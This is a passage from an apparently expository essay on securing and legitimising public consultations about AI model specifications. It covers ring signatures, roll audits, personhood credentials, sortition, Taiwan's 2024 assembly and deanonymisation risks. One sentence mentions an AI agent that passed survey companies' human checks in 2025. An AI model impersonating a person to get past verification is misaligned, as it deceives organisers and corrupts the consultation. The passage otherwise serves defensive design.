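Dividing the work makes ghosts harder to add, but outsiders still need a way to find those that get through. If the authority keeps a private register of the person behind each key, auditors can choose entries at random, ask the authority for those people's details, and contact them to confirm that each one exists, is eligible, and did enrol.

In the earlier example, the roll had 1,050 keys, of which 50 were ghosts. The chance that a random check of 60 entries misses every ghost is:

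(1000/1050) × (999/1049) × … × (941/991) ≈ 4.9%

The auditors therefore find at least one ghost about 95% of the time, although they contact fewer than 6% of the people on the roll.

The authority must not be able to predict or adjust the sample. Before the sample is chosen, it should freeze the register by publishing a hash of each person's details mixed with a random number, which prevents outsiders from guessing the details. A later public event, such as a lottery draw, can then determine which 60 entries the auditors check. If the register weren't frozen first, the authority could wait to see which fake entries had been picked and find a friend to claim each one.

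Sixty checks are too few for a close vote. The ghosts in the example produced a published result of 332 to 318, which 15 ghosts could have reversed. The auditors would have needed 189 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 15. The table gives the number of checks needed for the same confidence on rolls of two sizes.

| Ghost keys on the roll | Checks for 1,050 keys | Checks for 100,000 keys |
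|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | About 5,800 |
| 15 | 189 | About 18,100 |
| 5 | 473 | About 45,100 |

A large roll can be checked with a small audit if the result is clear. If 5% of keys would have to be false to change the outcome, about 60 checks are enough for a roll of almost any size. The auditors could make these checks before the consultation opens and more afterwards if the result is close.

Most of the checking should still happen before anyone contributes, because removing a ghost from the roll does not cancel its contribution. If the auditors find ghosts after the count, the organiser may have to discard the whole result.

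Auditors can do this work only if they can contact the people enrolled, so they know who enrolled, though not who wrote which contribution. Someone who would be at risk just for taking part, such as a dissident, has to trust the auditors and whoever runs the register to keep their name private.

The register could list the 1,050 names without recording who holds which of the 1,050 keys, and the auditors could still sample the names. Fifty ghost keys would require 50 extra names, which the auditors would be just as likely to find. The auditors would also ask each person they sampled to confirm that their own key was on the roll, in case the authority had replaced it with a ghost key. If someone broke the signatures with a quantum computer decades later, they would learn which key had made a comment, but the register would not show whose key it was. However, the authority would no longer know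 which key to cancel if somebody lost theirs.

### Entries that do not answer

Some real people will not reply to the auditors, because they have changed their email address, ignore messages from strangers or are on holiday. If a fifth of real people do not reply, a sample of 60 would include about 12 who are silent on an honest roll and about 14 on the roll with 50 ghosts. Chance alone moves these numbers by about three in either direction, so the auditors could not tell the two rolls apart by counting replies.

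If auditors counted silent entries as genuine, every ghost would pass. Counting them as fraudulent would be equally misleading, because 12 silent entries out of 60 would suggest about 210 ghosts on a roll that has none. Auditors therefore have to keep trying to reach people until few cases remain, if necessary by visiting them. They can make this easier by telling participants at enrolment that an auditor may contact them and that they will have, say, two weeks to reply. Anyone who misses that deadline could lose their place until they get in touch, provided the consultation has not yet opened.

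An answer can also be false, because an authority that supplies the phone numbers and email addresses can supply its own for the ghosts and have accomplices reply. AI makes this easier. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warned that people might soon be unable to tell an AI simulation from a person on a video call, but noted that AI systems cannot pass as people offline. Auditors should therefore find contact details from an independent source where possible and meet at least some people face to face. In a consultation that covers dozens of countries, they would need local partners, and each check would cost much more than an email.

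### People left off the roll

Auditors cannot find out who is missing from the roll by sampling it, so applicants need a way to complain and evidence that they applied.

When someone applies, the registrar can return a signed receipt that contains the applicant's public key and the date. If the key isn't on the provisional roll, the applicant can publish the receipt, which proves that the registrar received the application but doesn't name the applicant. An independent reviewer then asks the registrar for its reason and can order it to add the key before the roll freezes. Someone who cannot get a receipt can apply through another registrar or post a hash of their application in the public log.

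Auditors can also test for unfair refusals by recruiting eligible volunteers to apply like anyone else. In the earlier example, the authority changed the result by turning away 37 of a clause's 318 supporters, or about 12%. If it refused volunteers at the same rate, there would be about a 95% chance that it would turn away at least one of 25. The test works only if the authority believes the volunteers support the clause. A single refusal could also be an honest mistake, so auditors would need to look for a pattern.

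People without the required documents need another way to enrol. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and they call for fallback procedures that issuers have tested thoroughly and that are not too burdensome. A consultation could, for example, accept a community organisation's confirmation, but each extra route gives dishonest applicants another way to try to cheat.

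### Personhood credentials

Spot checks are poor at finding people who have enrolled twice. If the 50 extra keys belong to 50 real people who each hold two, every entry leads to a living person. The auditors would notice only if the sample included both of one person's keys, which would happen about 15% of the time with 60 checks. Finding duplicates requires checking the whole roll.

Personhood credentials move that check to the organisation that issues the credential. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, define one as a digital credential certifying that its issuer believes the holder is a real person to whom it has not already issued one. They require that the issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody can link a holder's uses of it across different online services, even if the issuer and the services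 share their records. They also mention public input on the design of AI systems as an emerging use.

Their sketch of the cryptography closely resembles a roll. The issuer keeps a list of public keys and lets each newly enrolled person add exactly one. Each person keeps their own private key. To use the credential, the holder proves that they own a key on the list without revealing which one, and the sketch includes ring signatures as one method for doing this. A service can tell whether someone has used it before by checking a value calculated from the credential and the service's identity, which works like a linkage tag. To check for duplicates, the issuer can record which identity numbers it has already used without recording which credential it gave each person.

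Credentials should also expire or require regular checks, so that a stolen or sold one does not work indefinitely.

The limit applies per issuer, and Adler and colleagues want there to be several issuers. With only one, people who object to its methods have to accept them or stay out, and the issuer gains power over everyone who needs a credential. Several issuers could use different evidence, such as government documents, biometrics or social connections, and someone who lost a credential could get another elsewhere. IPTF adds that if one source fails, people can still enrol through the others.

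But someone who qualifies with three issuers can hold three credentials and, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, open three accounts on a service that accepts them all. If 100 of 1,000 participants did this and everyone else used one credential, those 100 would control 300 of 1,200 contributions, or 25% instead of 10%. That is far better than unlimited accounts, and Adler and colleagues mainly aim to prevent large-scale deception, but it is not good enough for a close vote. In the example where 318 people supported a clause and 282 opposed it, 19 opponents using all three credentials would add 38 responses, and the clause would lose by 320 to 318.

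Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* reports Vitalik Buterin's objection that enforcing one identity per person creates risks even when zero-knowledge proofs protect people's privacy. EthSystems cites his proposal that the cost of holding N identities should rise with N², so that a few are affordable and thousands are not. A consultation does need to limit each person to one key on its own roll, but it does not need one identity per person for all purposes, because its tags do not have to match those in any other setting.

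Adler and colleagues suggest two ways to combine a choice of issuers with a stricter limit per person. A service could accept issuers whose eligibility rules do not overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Or issuers that rely on the same identity document could privately check whether another issuer had already used it.

### Turning an identity number into an anonymous identifier

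Such a check must detect when an identity number is used twice without revealing the number to whoever runs the check. Publishing hashes is unsafe, since anyone can hash all the possible numbers and compare the results. A pseudorandom function adds a secret key to the calculation. The same number always gives the same result, but nobody can compute the result without the key.

An *oblivious* pseudorandom function lets a server apply its key to a number that it cannot see. In the *threshold* version, several servers hold shares of the key and a minimum number of them have to take part. Ibragimov (2025), in *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, sets out the algebra. In the notation of the ring signature scheme, it works like this:

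1. The participant's software hashes the identity number to P, one of the powers of g.
2. It picks a secret random number r and sends P^r to each server.
3. Each server raises that number to the power of its own key share and returns the result, with a proof that it used the right share.
4. The software multiplies the replies together. The exponents add up, so this gives P^(rk), where k is the sum of the shares.
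5. It raises the result to the power 1/r, modulo q, which removes r and leaves P^k. This is the anonymous identifier.

We can see why the identifier is always the same by using the small numbers from earlier, p = 23 and q = 11. Suppose someone's identity number hashes to P = 3, and three servers hold the shares 2, 5 and 7. The software picks r = 5 and sends 13, the remainder when 3^5 is divided by 23. The servers reply with 8, 4 and 9, whose product leaves remainder 12 on division by 23. Since 5 × 9 leaves remainder 1 on division by 11, raising 12 to the ninth power undoes r, and 12^9 leaves remainder 4 on division by 23.

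If the same person tries to enrol again, the software might pick r = 2. The servers receive 9 and reply with 12, 8 and 4, whose product leaves remainder 16. Raising 16 to the sixth power undoes r and also leaves remainder 4. The servers received two unrelated requests, 13 and 9, but both lead to the identifier 4, so the authority can reject the second enrolment.

The servers cannot learn anything about the identity number from a request alone, because any number could produce the same request with a suitable r. They can still see when the request arrives and the internet address it came from. EthSystems warns that individual operators could compile a census of the people who enrolled, and recommends using a network such as Tor.

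The key has to be split because anyone who holds all of it can calculate the identifier for every possible identity number. For ten-digit numbers, at 50 microseconds each, this would take one processor core about six days. IPTF confirms that any group of servers that meets the threshold could do the same. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* therefore plans for three servers that all have to take part. This protects everyone as long as at least one server is honest, but enrolment stops if any of them fails. Other versions need only some of the servers, and IPTF reports that the company TACEO runs a threshold network of 13 servers.

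Participants could also abuse the system by requesting the identifiers for other people's numbers. The system prevents this by requiring them to prove that each request comes from an identity they control, without revealing that identity.

Buccafurri and Licciardi give the job to a central service instead. Several identity providers each turn a person's identity number into a different pseudonym, and the service stores only the pseudonyms. When someone without a token tries to enrol, their provider works with the others to compute that person's possible pseudonyms, and the service looks for a match. The provider that enrols the person still sees the identity number. The published equations also need correcting, because they calculate a correction factor modulo one provider's number and then use it modulo the central service's. Buccafurri and Licciardi leave dishonest providers to future work,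 although the critics worry mainly about dishonest enrollers.

### The Proof-of-Uniqueness prototype

*Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, August 2026) describes a working prototype that connects an identity credential to a threshold function and a public registry. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Uniqueness for Decentralized Systems* (Vozda) explains the steps of an earlier version.

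A trusted issuer checks a person's identity and signs a credential that includes the person's public key. The person's browser derives a private identifier from the credential and blinds it with a random number to form a request. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the request came from a validly signed credential, and signs the request with the person's private key so that a thief who has copied only the credential file cannot use it.

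The servers apply their shares of the key, and the browser checks that they did so correctly. The browser then removes the random number to obtain the anonymous identifier, and produces a second proof that ties the identifier to the credential and the servers' reply. A program on the blockchain records the enrolment if this proof is valid, the issuer is accepted, the credential has not expired and the identifier is not already in the registry. By contrast, outsiders cannot inspect the register kept by the single verifier in *SmartphoneDemocracy*.

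Constructing a proof takes about 65 seconds on a single thread of a desktop computer, which is slow for a website but tolerable for something people do once before a consultation. The proof is only 2,144 bytes. The team ran all three servers locally, so the test shows that the software works, but not how well independent organisations would run it or resist pressure to collude.

The guarantee of one enrolment per person depends on each person having one stable identifier across all issuers. In the earlier version, the private identifier included the credential's start date, so someone who renewed their credential would have received a new identifier and could have enrolled again. The August version uses a fixed identifier that the issuer certifies. Lin and colleagues' system would have the same problem with renewals, because it compares hashes of whole credentials, including their dates.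 People with two nationalities could also have two identity numbers, which could let them enrol twice in a cross-border consultation. If the servers changed their key, everyone's identifier would change.

Vozda and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not protect confidentiality against an issuer that probes its own identifiers. The issuer knows the identifier it certified for each person. It could sign a second credential for the same person with a key of its own, send a request to the servers, and search the registry for the result to learn whether that person had enrolled. IPTF recommends a public record of requests to the servers, which might expose an issuer that did this to thousands of people but would be less likely to expose a few targeted searches.

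If participants signed their comments with linkable ring signatures, this probing would not reveal what anyone had written, because each signature's tag depends on the participant's private key, which the issuer does not have.

A dishonest issuer can also invent people. If it certifies 50 made-up identifiers, the servers turn them into 50 different anonymous identifiers and the registry accepts them all. Vozda points out that zero-knowledge proofs can show that an issuer signed a credential, but not that the issuer behaved honestly. *BioBind* (2026), which links a biometric duplicate check to anonymous proofs, likewise guarantees one identifier per person only if the people enrolled are unique. The threshold function is therefore most useful alongside spot checks, because it searches the whole roll for repeated identity numbers while auditors look for numbers that belong to no real person.

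### Adding people who vouch for each other

Another way to limit a dishonest issuer is to require evidence it does not control. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines personhood credentials with relationship credentials, which people issue to each other to record reputation and real-world contact. It defines the security and privacy properties such a system should have, including resistance to Sybil attacks, and gives constructions that achieve them using zero-knowledge proofs. The framework can also use evidence from people who have met a participant, whereas Vozda and colleagues' prototype relies entirely on issuers to establish that people are real.

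LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration in which two open-source software contributors, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and issue each other relationship credentials. Alice later applies for contributor access to a project by presenting her personhood credential and the relationship credential from Bob. In a related design, OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)*, the holder can prove that both people belong to the same community without revealing either person's identifier.

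For a consultation, the authority could require every new participant to hold an issuer's credential and have several existing members vouch for them. Enrolling a ghost would then take accomplices as well as a corrupt issuer. But Douceur's objection applies again, since ghosts already on the roll can vouch for new ones.

EthSystems proposes to limit this with a voucher budget. Each newcomer needs three vouchers, and each member can give only two in a lifetime. If T false members admit S more, they can give at most 2(T + S) vouchers and need 3S, so S cannot exceed 2T. False members can therefore at most triple in number, whereas Douceur's attackers could multiply without limit. But 20 colluding members still have enough vouchers to admit 38 fakes, which would overturn the 318 to 282 vote if an issuer also supplied the credentials.

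The same arithmetic also limits how many honest people can join. If every newcomer needs three vouchers and every member can give only two, a community that starts with 1,000 members can never admit more than 2,000 others. An open consultation would soon reach that limit unless the authority kept adding founding members, and each time it would again be deciding who could join. Real people who know no existing members would also struggle to enrol.

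A group of ghosts that vouch mostly for each other might stand out to auditors on a map of who vouched for whom. But EthSystems plans to keep that map hidden because it would expose people's relationships, so auditors would be unable to search it for such groups.

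## The case for random selection instead of open participation

Dividing and auditing enrolment can ensure that each volunteer in a consultation counts once, but it cannot make the volunteers representative of the population. Some people therefore prefer random selection, in which the organiser chooses participants by lot from the population instead of admitting everyone who applies.

### Volunteers and the public

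Self-selection bias arises when the people who choose to take part differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of a country's 10 million adults support a clause in a model specification. Most supporters are content with the text, so only 1% respond to a consultation, while 3% of opponents do. The organiser receives 60,000 responses in favour and 120,000 against, so support appears to be 33%. This estimate is wrong even though every signature is valid, every tag is different, and the roll contains no ghost keys. If ten times as many people on each side responded, the figure would still be 33%. If a random sample of 1,000 adults all answered, the result would usually be within about three percentage points of the true 60%.

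The organiser also has to decide which public it wants to hear from. After running a workshop on public feedback about AI, Dai (2026) discusses three answers in *Who is the public?*. The first is the users of AI products. Their chat transcripts and forum posts show how people use AI in real situations, but little about why they used it or what happened afterwards. The second is people who take part in studies and polls. Researchers can ask them more detailed questions, but academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and nobody at the workshop was sure how this affects who signs up. Dai thinks polls are useful mainly for coarse judgements. The third is anyone who wants to report something, which is roughly the group an open consultation attracts.

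One speaker at the workshop showed polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer that enrolled participants through its own product accounts would therefore probably hear from people who like AI more than most people do, even if it checked every identity perfectly.

### Counting comments or reading them

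A developer may not need a count at all. US agencies face a similar question when they invite comments on draft rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted Recommendation 2021-1 on mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments submitted under someone else's name. According to The Regulatory Review's *Preventing Mass Comment Wars* (2021), the Conference warns in the recommendation's preamble that agencies may face delays and legal problems if they handle such comments badly.

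Several legal scholars who responded to the recommendation discussed whether comments should work like votes. Pierce, in *The Harmful Public Misperception that Rulemaking is a Plebiscite*, blames all three kinds of comment on the mistaken belief that the number of comments for and against a rule measures public opinion and should influence the agency. Herz (2021), in *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, writes that agencies, courts and academics agree that rulemaking is not a referendum. He asks what thousands of near-identical comments add if agencies read comments instead of counting them.

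On this view, agencies should not use the count of contributions, even though linkable ring signatures would make it more accurate. An AI developer may choose to use it, and Anthropic let votes decide which statements went into its 2023 public constitution. But a developer that treats a consultation as a vote needs to know whom the voters represent, as well as that each voted once.

Reading comments for their content does not mean leaving decisions to experts. In *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, Mendelson (2021) supported the recommendation but argued that comments from ordinary people are relevant and useful in many rulemakings.

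*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) divides the task of setting an AI system's rules into three steps: identifying the reasons that matter, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. For the first step, one good contribution can be enough. If a nurse explains that a model's refusal to discuss drug doses puts patients at risk, the developer learns of the problem whether one nurse writes or 500 do. The number of people who agree matters only when someone has to judge how strong the reason is.

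Random selection is poor at that first step. If one person in 5,000 has the experience that reveals a flaw in the specification, a random panel of 1,000 has only about an 18% chance of including anyone with that experience. An open call is much more likely to reach them. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that different methods could handle different steps, so a developer could collect reasons and examples from anyone and ask a random panel to weigh them. The open call would still benefit from some limit on how much each person can submit, because a flood of submissions uses up the readers' time.

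### How selection by lot works

*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) quotes the OECD's two aims for random selection. Nearly everyone should have an equal chance of being invited, and the final group should be "a microcosm of society". In a citizens' assembly, the people selected then learn about an issue and discuss it before making recommendations.

If everyone accepted their invitation, an organiser could meet both aims by drawing names from the whole population. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains that organisers work in two stages because many people decline. They first invite a large random sample, and the people who accept form a pool. A computer program then draws the panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and region.

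The quotas are necessary because people still select themselves into the pool at the first stage. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes the pool as "usually highly self-selected", and points out that correcting its skew makes it impossible to give every member the same chance. Suppose half the population has a university degree, but 900 of the 1,000 people in the pool do. A panel of 100 that matches the population needs 50 people from each group. Pool members without a degree then have a 50% chance of selection, compared with about 5.6% for those with one.

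Quotas also depend on what people say about themselves. In this example, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would be about nine times as likely to get a seat. Quotas correct only for the characteristics they cover. If volunteers are unusually interested in AI, whether or not they have degrees, the panel will be too, even though it matches the population on education.

Many panels can satisfy the same quotas, so the program also needs a rule for choosing among them. The method in *Maximally Random Sortition* makes the draw as random as the constraints allow, so organisers cannot steer it toward people they prefer.

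AI companies already use similar recruited samples. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) reports that two forums run by Meta with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,500 people from six countries to discuss AI chatbots and agents. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. OpenAI and Anthropic each recruited about 1,000 people for their own exercises but did not have them deliberate in this way.

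### Taiwan's assembly by text message

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages at random and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.9%. They selected participants to match the population by gender, age and place of residence, and 447 people attended. The results cover the 436 people, about one for every 460 messages, who stayed throughout and completed questionnaires before and after.

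Audrey Tang, the ministry's founding minister, called the method a "lottocracy" and compared the people who received a message to jurors. Jurors generally have to attend, but more than 99% of the people who received a message did not reply. The ministry also planned to recruit about 50 digital professionals outside the lottery, through companies and online networks.

The participants differed from the population in ways that the quotas did not correct. The ministry's selection criteria did not include education, although Tang said that the participants mirrored the population in education as well as gender and residence. More than a third of them had a postgraduate degree, and only 11.7% had no education beyond high school. 92.7% needed a computer or the internet at work, whereas the organisers had aimed for about 54%, the national figure for employees. Nobody from the outlying Kinmen and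 Matsu islands took part, so the organisers gave the islands' share to other regions when weighting the answers.

The assembly still showed that one large majority was much less firm than a count of first reactions would have suggested. Participants met in groups of about ten, with briefing materials and a session with experts. Agreement that large platforms should have to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from about 83% before the discussion to 56% afterwards. Support for most other proposals changed by less than ten percentage points. The comparison cannot show whether other participants, the experts or the briefing materials changed people's minds.

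Participants also leaned towards giving each platform user a unique anonymous digital identity, which is close to what a personhood credential provides.

Accounts of the assembly's influence differ. The ministry wrote that the results could serve as a reference for the authorities, and linked them to an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. Tang said that the participants' proposals became law within two months, and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. If the law caused that fall, this is evidence for the law, but much weaker evidence that choosing participants by lot produced better proposals than an open consultation would have.

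### Landemore's case for asking everyone first

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, nevertheless wants to begin with mass participation. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a global process in three stages:

1. AI platforms ask people around the world what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a short interim text, showing where regions disagree.
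2. Participants discuss the text with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

If there were a few years to spare, Landemore would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible. She starts with the platforms because she thinks the decisions may come before that could happen, and because no government has direct contact with so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025.

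She accepts that a text based on a "possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would have limited legitimacy. But she argues that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. She thinks an imperfect text that people can amend is better than leaving the decisions to a few companies and governments.

The comparison works only if the correction happens. Women in many countries waited more than a century for the vote, and Landemore wants to start quickly because there may be little time. If the later stages never happen, the text written by AI users and AI models will be the final one. She recognises a related problem with the models, since an investigation by *The Economist* found that their values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. She suggests using several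 models, so that there is a record of their disagreements for others to check.

Her first stage would also face the problems that linkable ring signatures address. She does not explain how platforms would stop one person from answering through several accounts, and the companies would hold people's answers alongside their chat histories.

There is also a practical argument for the middle stage. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, while open comment periods reach many more people but give them little chance to discuss the issues with each other. They expect AI to make larger discussions affordable by prompting people to reflect, summarising contributions and moderating. They also warn that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority views, which matters if a summary becomes the draft of a constitution.

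By September, Landemore was putting more emphasis on independence. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay she wrote with Tang, called for a global citizens' assembly that neither AI companies nor national governments would control.

### What authority the public's input has

An organiser can choose participants well and then ignore them. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale called the Democracy Levels, which measures how much decision-making power an organisation has handed over. Applied to a model specification, the levels look like this:

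| Level | Who decides what the specification says |
|---|---|
| L0 | The developer alone |
| L1 | The developer, after hearing public recommendations that it interprets as it likes |
| L2 | A public process writes the text, which takes effect unless the developer changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| L3 | A public process writes the text, and the developer must adopt it if it is feasible |
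| L4 | As L3, but the process starts automatically when a set condition is met, such as the release of a new model |
| L5 | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise at about L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and decide which to accept. Meta's forums are also at L1, despite their representative samples. Microsoft's 2026 consultation cannot be above L1, because Microsoft decides which comments to use. Even the final text in Landemore's plan would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

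Only a commitment from the developer, not a lottery or a signature scheme, can move a consultation up this scale. But the quality of the process matters more as its authority grows, and Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an organisation to the result of a poor one. Their tests include representation (how well decisions reflect the affected population) and robustness (how well the process withstands manipulation). An open consultation with signatures and a sound roll would do well on robustness but could fail on representation. It might reasonably inform a developer at L1, but a developer that promised to adopt the result at L3 would have a much stronger reason to use a random panel.

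### Whether random selection avoids enrolment

Random selection makes enrolment easier because an organiser has to check a few hundred people instead of everyone who might want to comment. Ovadya and colleagues note that deliberative processes, which generally choose participants by lot, can work in places with little identity infrastructure.

Attackers also cannot volunteer under random selection. If an organiser like Taiwan's sends 200,000 messages to phone numbers drawn at random from 20 million in use, an attacker who controls 1,000 of the 20 million will receive about ten invitations. If the attacker answers all ten and 1,760 honest people reply, the attacker has 0.6% of the pool and can expect two or three of the 447 seats. In an open consultation that accepted one contribution per phone number, the same attacker could contribute 1,000 times.

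The low response rate still helps the attacker. Someone with 0.005% of the phone numbers gets more than 100 times that share of the pool, because attackers reply and most honest people don't.

Random selection still requires a list or other source to draw from. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) explains that organisers in Britain and the United States, which have no population register, invite households from postal lists. These lists under-represent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that don't speak English, among others. Liu's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) reports that organisers in Taiwan used randomly generated mobile numbers instead of a list of names. This gave people with two phones two chances of an invitation and excluded people without a phone. For a model used worldwide, no single list comes close to covering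 the population. A developer could draw from its own accounts, but the sample would include only its users.

Someone also has to run the draw, and both participants and outsiders have to trust them. When Taiwan's invitations went out, someone submitted one to the fact-checking site Cofacts. A contributor called ETT judged it very probably genuine because it came from the government's text-message number, 111, and linked to a government web address. These details were evidence that the invitation was official, but not that the recipients were chosen at random or that the organisers had not favoured certain people in the pool.

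Random selection makes enrolment smaller and harder to flood, but it still depends on an honest recruiter. A dishonest one could invent panel members, as an enrolment authority can invent keyholders. The same precautions would help, such as freezing the pool before a public draw and having auditors contact some of the people chosen. The recruiter must also confirm that each participant is the person it selected. Otherwise someone could give their invitation link to a friend, or to an AI agent like the one that passed survey companies' checks in 2025.

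### A ring for a panel of 1,000

A random panel can use linkable ring signatures too. After the draw, each of the 1,000 members generates a key pair, and the recruiter publishes the public keys as the roll. Members then sign their answers and send them through an anonymous channel to the AI developer that sponsors the panel. In an ordinary survey, the recruiter and sponsor can often match names to answers if they cooperate. Here, the recruiter knows who the members are and the developer has their answers, but the signatures don't reveal which member gave which answer.

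As in an open consultation, outsiders could recount the answers, and the sponsor could not invent any for members who didn't reply.

Preventing repeat contributions would be a smaller benefit, since a recruiter can already give each member a single-use link. But if each member signs the questionnaires before and after the discussion under the same label, the matching tags would also let researchers compare that person's two sets of answers without knowing who gave them. Taiwan's analysis relied on comparisons of this kind.

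Everyone knows the panel has 1,000 members, so the recruiter could not add extra ghost keys unnoticed, but it could still give seats to invented people.

The signatures would need little storage or computing time. With the 2004 scheme, 1,000 signatures would take up about 33 MB, and one processor core could check them all in a little over three minutes.

Anonymity would make the survey harder to run. The recruiter could not send reminders only to the members who hadn't answered, because it wouldn't know who they were. The researchers would need each member's age group and region to weight the results, so members would have to include these details in their signed answers. In Taiwan, only about ten participants came from the eastern region, so a signed answer that gave this region would have had few possible authors. The signatures would protect members' anonymity only in the questionnaires,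 since members of a discussion group can see and hear each other.

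## Can anyone work out who wrote a contribution?

Supporters of linkable ring signatures promise participants that neither the AI developer nor the enrolment authority can find out who wrote which comment. But an authority that generates participants' private keys can immediately work out who wrote each comment. Even if participants generate their keys on their own devices, an observer could still try to identify them by looking for a flaw in the signature scheme, studying how and when contributions arrived, comparing contributions with participants' other writing, or forcing participants to hand over their keys.

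### What the proofs of anonymity cover

Cryptographers usually define anonymity with a game. An attacker names two members of the ring, and one of the two, chosen at random, signs a message. The attacker then guesses which one signed. The scheme is anonymous if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power can do noticeably better than guessing at random.

In a linkable scheme, the attacker could tell which of the two members signed by obtaining another signature from one of them and comparing the tags. The usual rules forbid this, so they cover only people who sign once. In *On the Anonymity of Linkable Ring Signatures*, Bultel and Olivier-Anclin (2024) found that almost none of the published definitions guarantee that people stay anonymous once their signatures are linked. To prove it, they built two schemes that satisfy most of the definitions but reveal the signer after two signatures.

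An invented scheme shows how signing twice can reveal the signer. Suppose each member's software picks a secret straight line that starts at the member's number on the roll, and adds a random point from that line to every signature. Many lines pass through one point, so a single signature doesn't identify the signer, but two different points fix the line. If someone's signatures contain the points (2, 47) and (3, 52), the line rises by 5 at each step and starts at 37, so the signer is member 37.

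Bultel and Olivier-Anclin recommend a stricter definition, already used in some earlier work, that requires signers to stay hidden even after their signatures are linked. They also let the attacker generate some of the ring's keys, as an authority with ghost keys would. Their two leaky schemes do not meet this definition. Most of the published schemes they surveyed appear to have been designed to meet it, so the weakness was mainly in the definitions. An organiser should still ask for a proof that a scheme meets the stricter one.

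A software error can cause the same leak in a sound scheme. The 2004 scheme needs a new secret random number, u, for every signature. In the earlier worked example, member 2 had the private key 5, used u = 4, and answered the challenge 10 with the response 9. Suppose the software uses u = 4 again for a second comment and the challenge is 7. The response is 4 − 5 × 7, which is 2 modulo 11. Subtracting the second response from the first removes u and leaves 7 = −3x modulo 11, where x is the private key, so x = 5. An observer can repeat this calculation for each member on the roll and check the result against that member's public key.

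The flaw that Balla and Chaidos found in the LLRing family affects the count rather than anonymity, although they call it an "unlinkability vulnerability". Hui and Chau (2024) announced the scheme in March 2024, with electronic voting among its intended uses, and the flaw became public sixteen months later. Balla and Chaidos also found a similar attack on a 2025 scheme called Threshold Ring Referral. They repair LLRing by returning to a safe way of constructing the public base numbers.

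### How a large crowd becomes a small one

A ring signature hides its author among all the keys in the ring, but other information can narrow the choice without anyone attacking the signature. Suppose a roll has 10,000 people, and the organiser publishes each commenter's country and age group so that researchers can weight the results. Only 300 people on the roll live in Portugal, and 36 of them are under 25. Internet providers' records show that three of those 36 connected to the Tor network in the ten minutes before a comment from that group appeared. The anonymity set has fallen from 10,000 to three.

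A few ordinary details are often enough to identify someone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postal code, birth date and gender together identified 87% of the US population (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*).

Published totals can also reveal opinions. If a table shows that all four respondents in a small group opposed a clause, anyone who knows that a particular member of the group responded also knows that person's view. The organiser can avoid this by merging small groups before publishing the table.

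The time a comment is sent can be just as revealing. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026), a study of a privacy system on the Ethereum blockchain, describes earlier research in which a timing attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against people who reached a blockchain through somebody else's server. A consultation could make such attacks harder by releasing comments once a day in random order, and participants' software could wait a random number of hours before sending them.

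Small rings are especially risky for people who sign more than once. Suppose the roll has 100,000 keys and, for each signature, the software combines the signer's key with 999 others chosen at random. When a participant revises a comment, the matching tag shows that the author's key is in both rings. The two rings share only about ten other keys, so the anonymity set falls from 1,000 to about 11. After a third signature, the author's key would usually be the only one common to all three rings. Software that uses small rings must therefore keep the same ring for each participant throughout the consultation.

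### Tracing Monero payments

Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, has used linkable ring signatures for years. The ring for each payment contains the coin the payer is spending and several decoys, which are coins from other transactions. A linkage tag, which Monero calls a key image, prevents anyone from spending the same coin twice.

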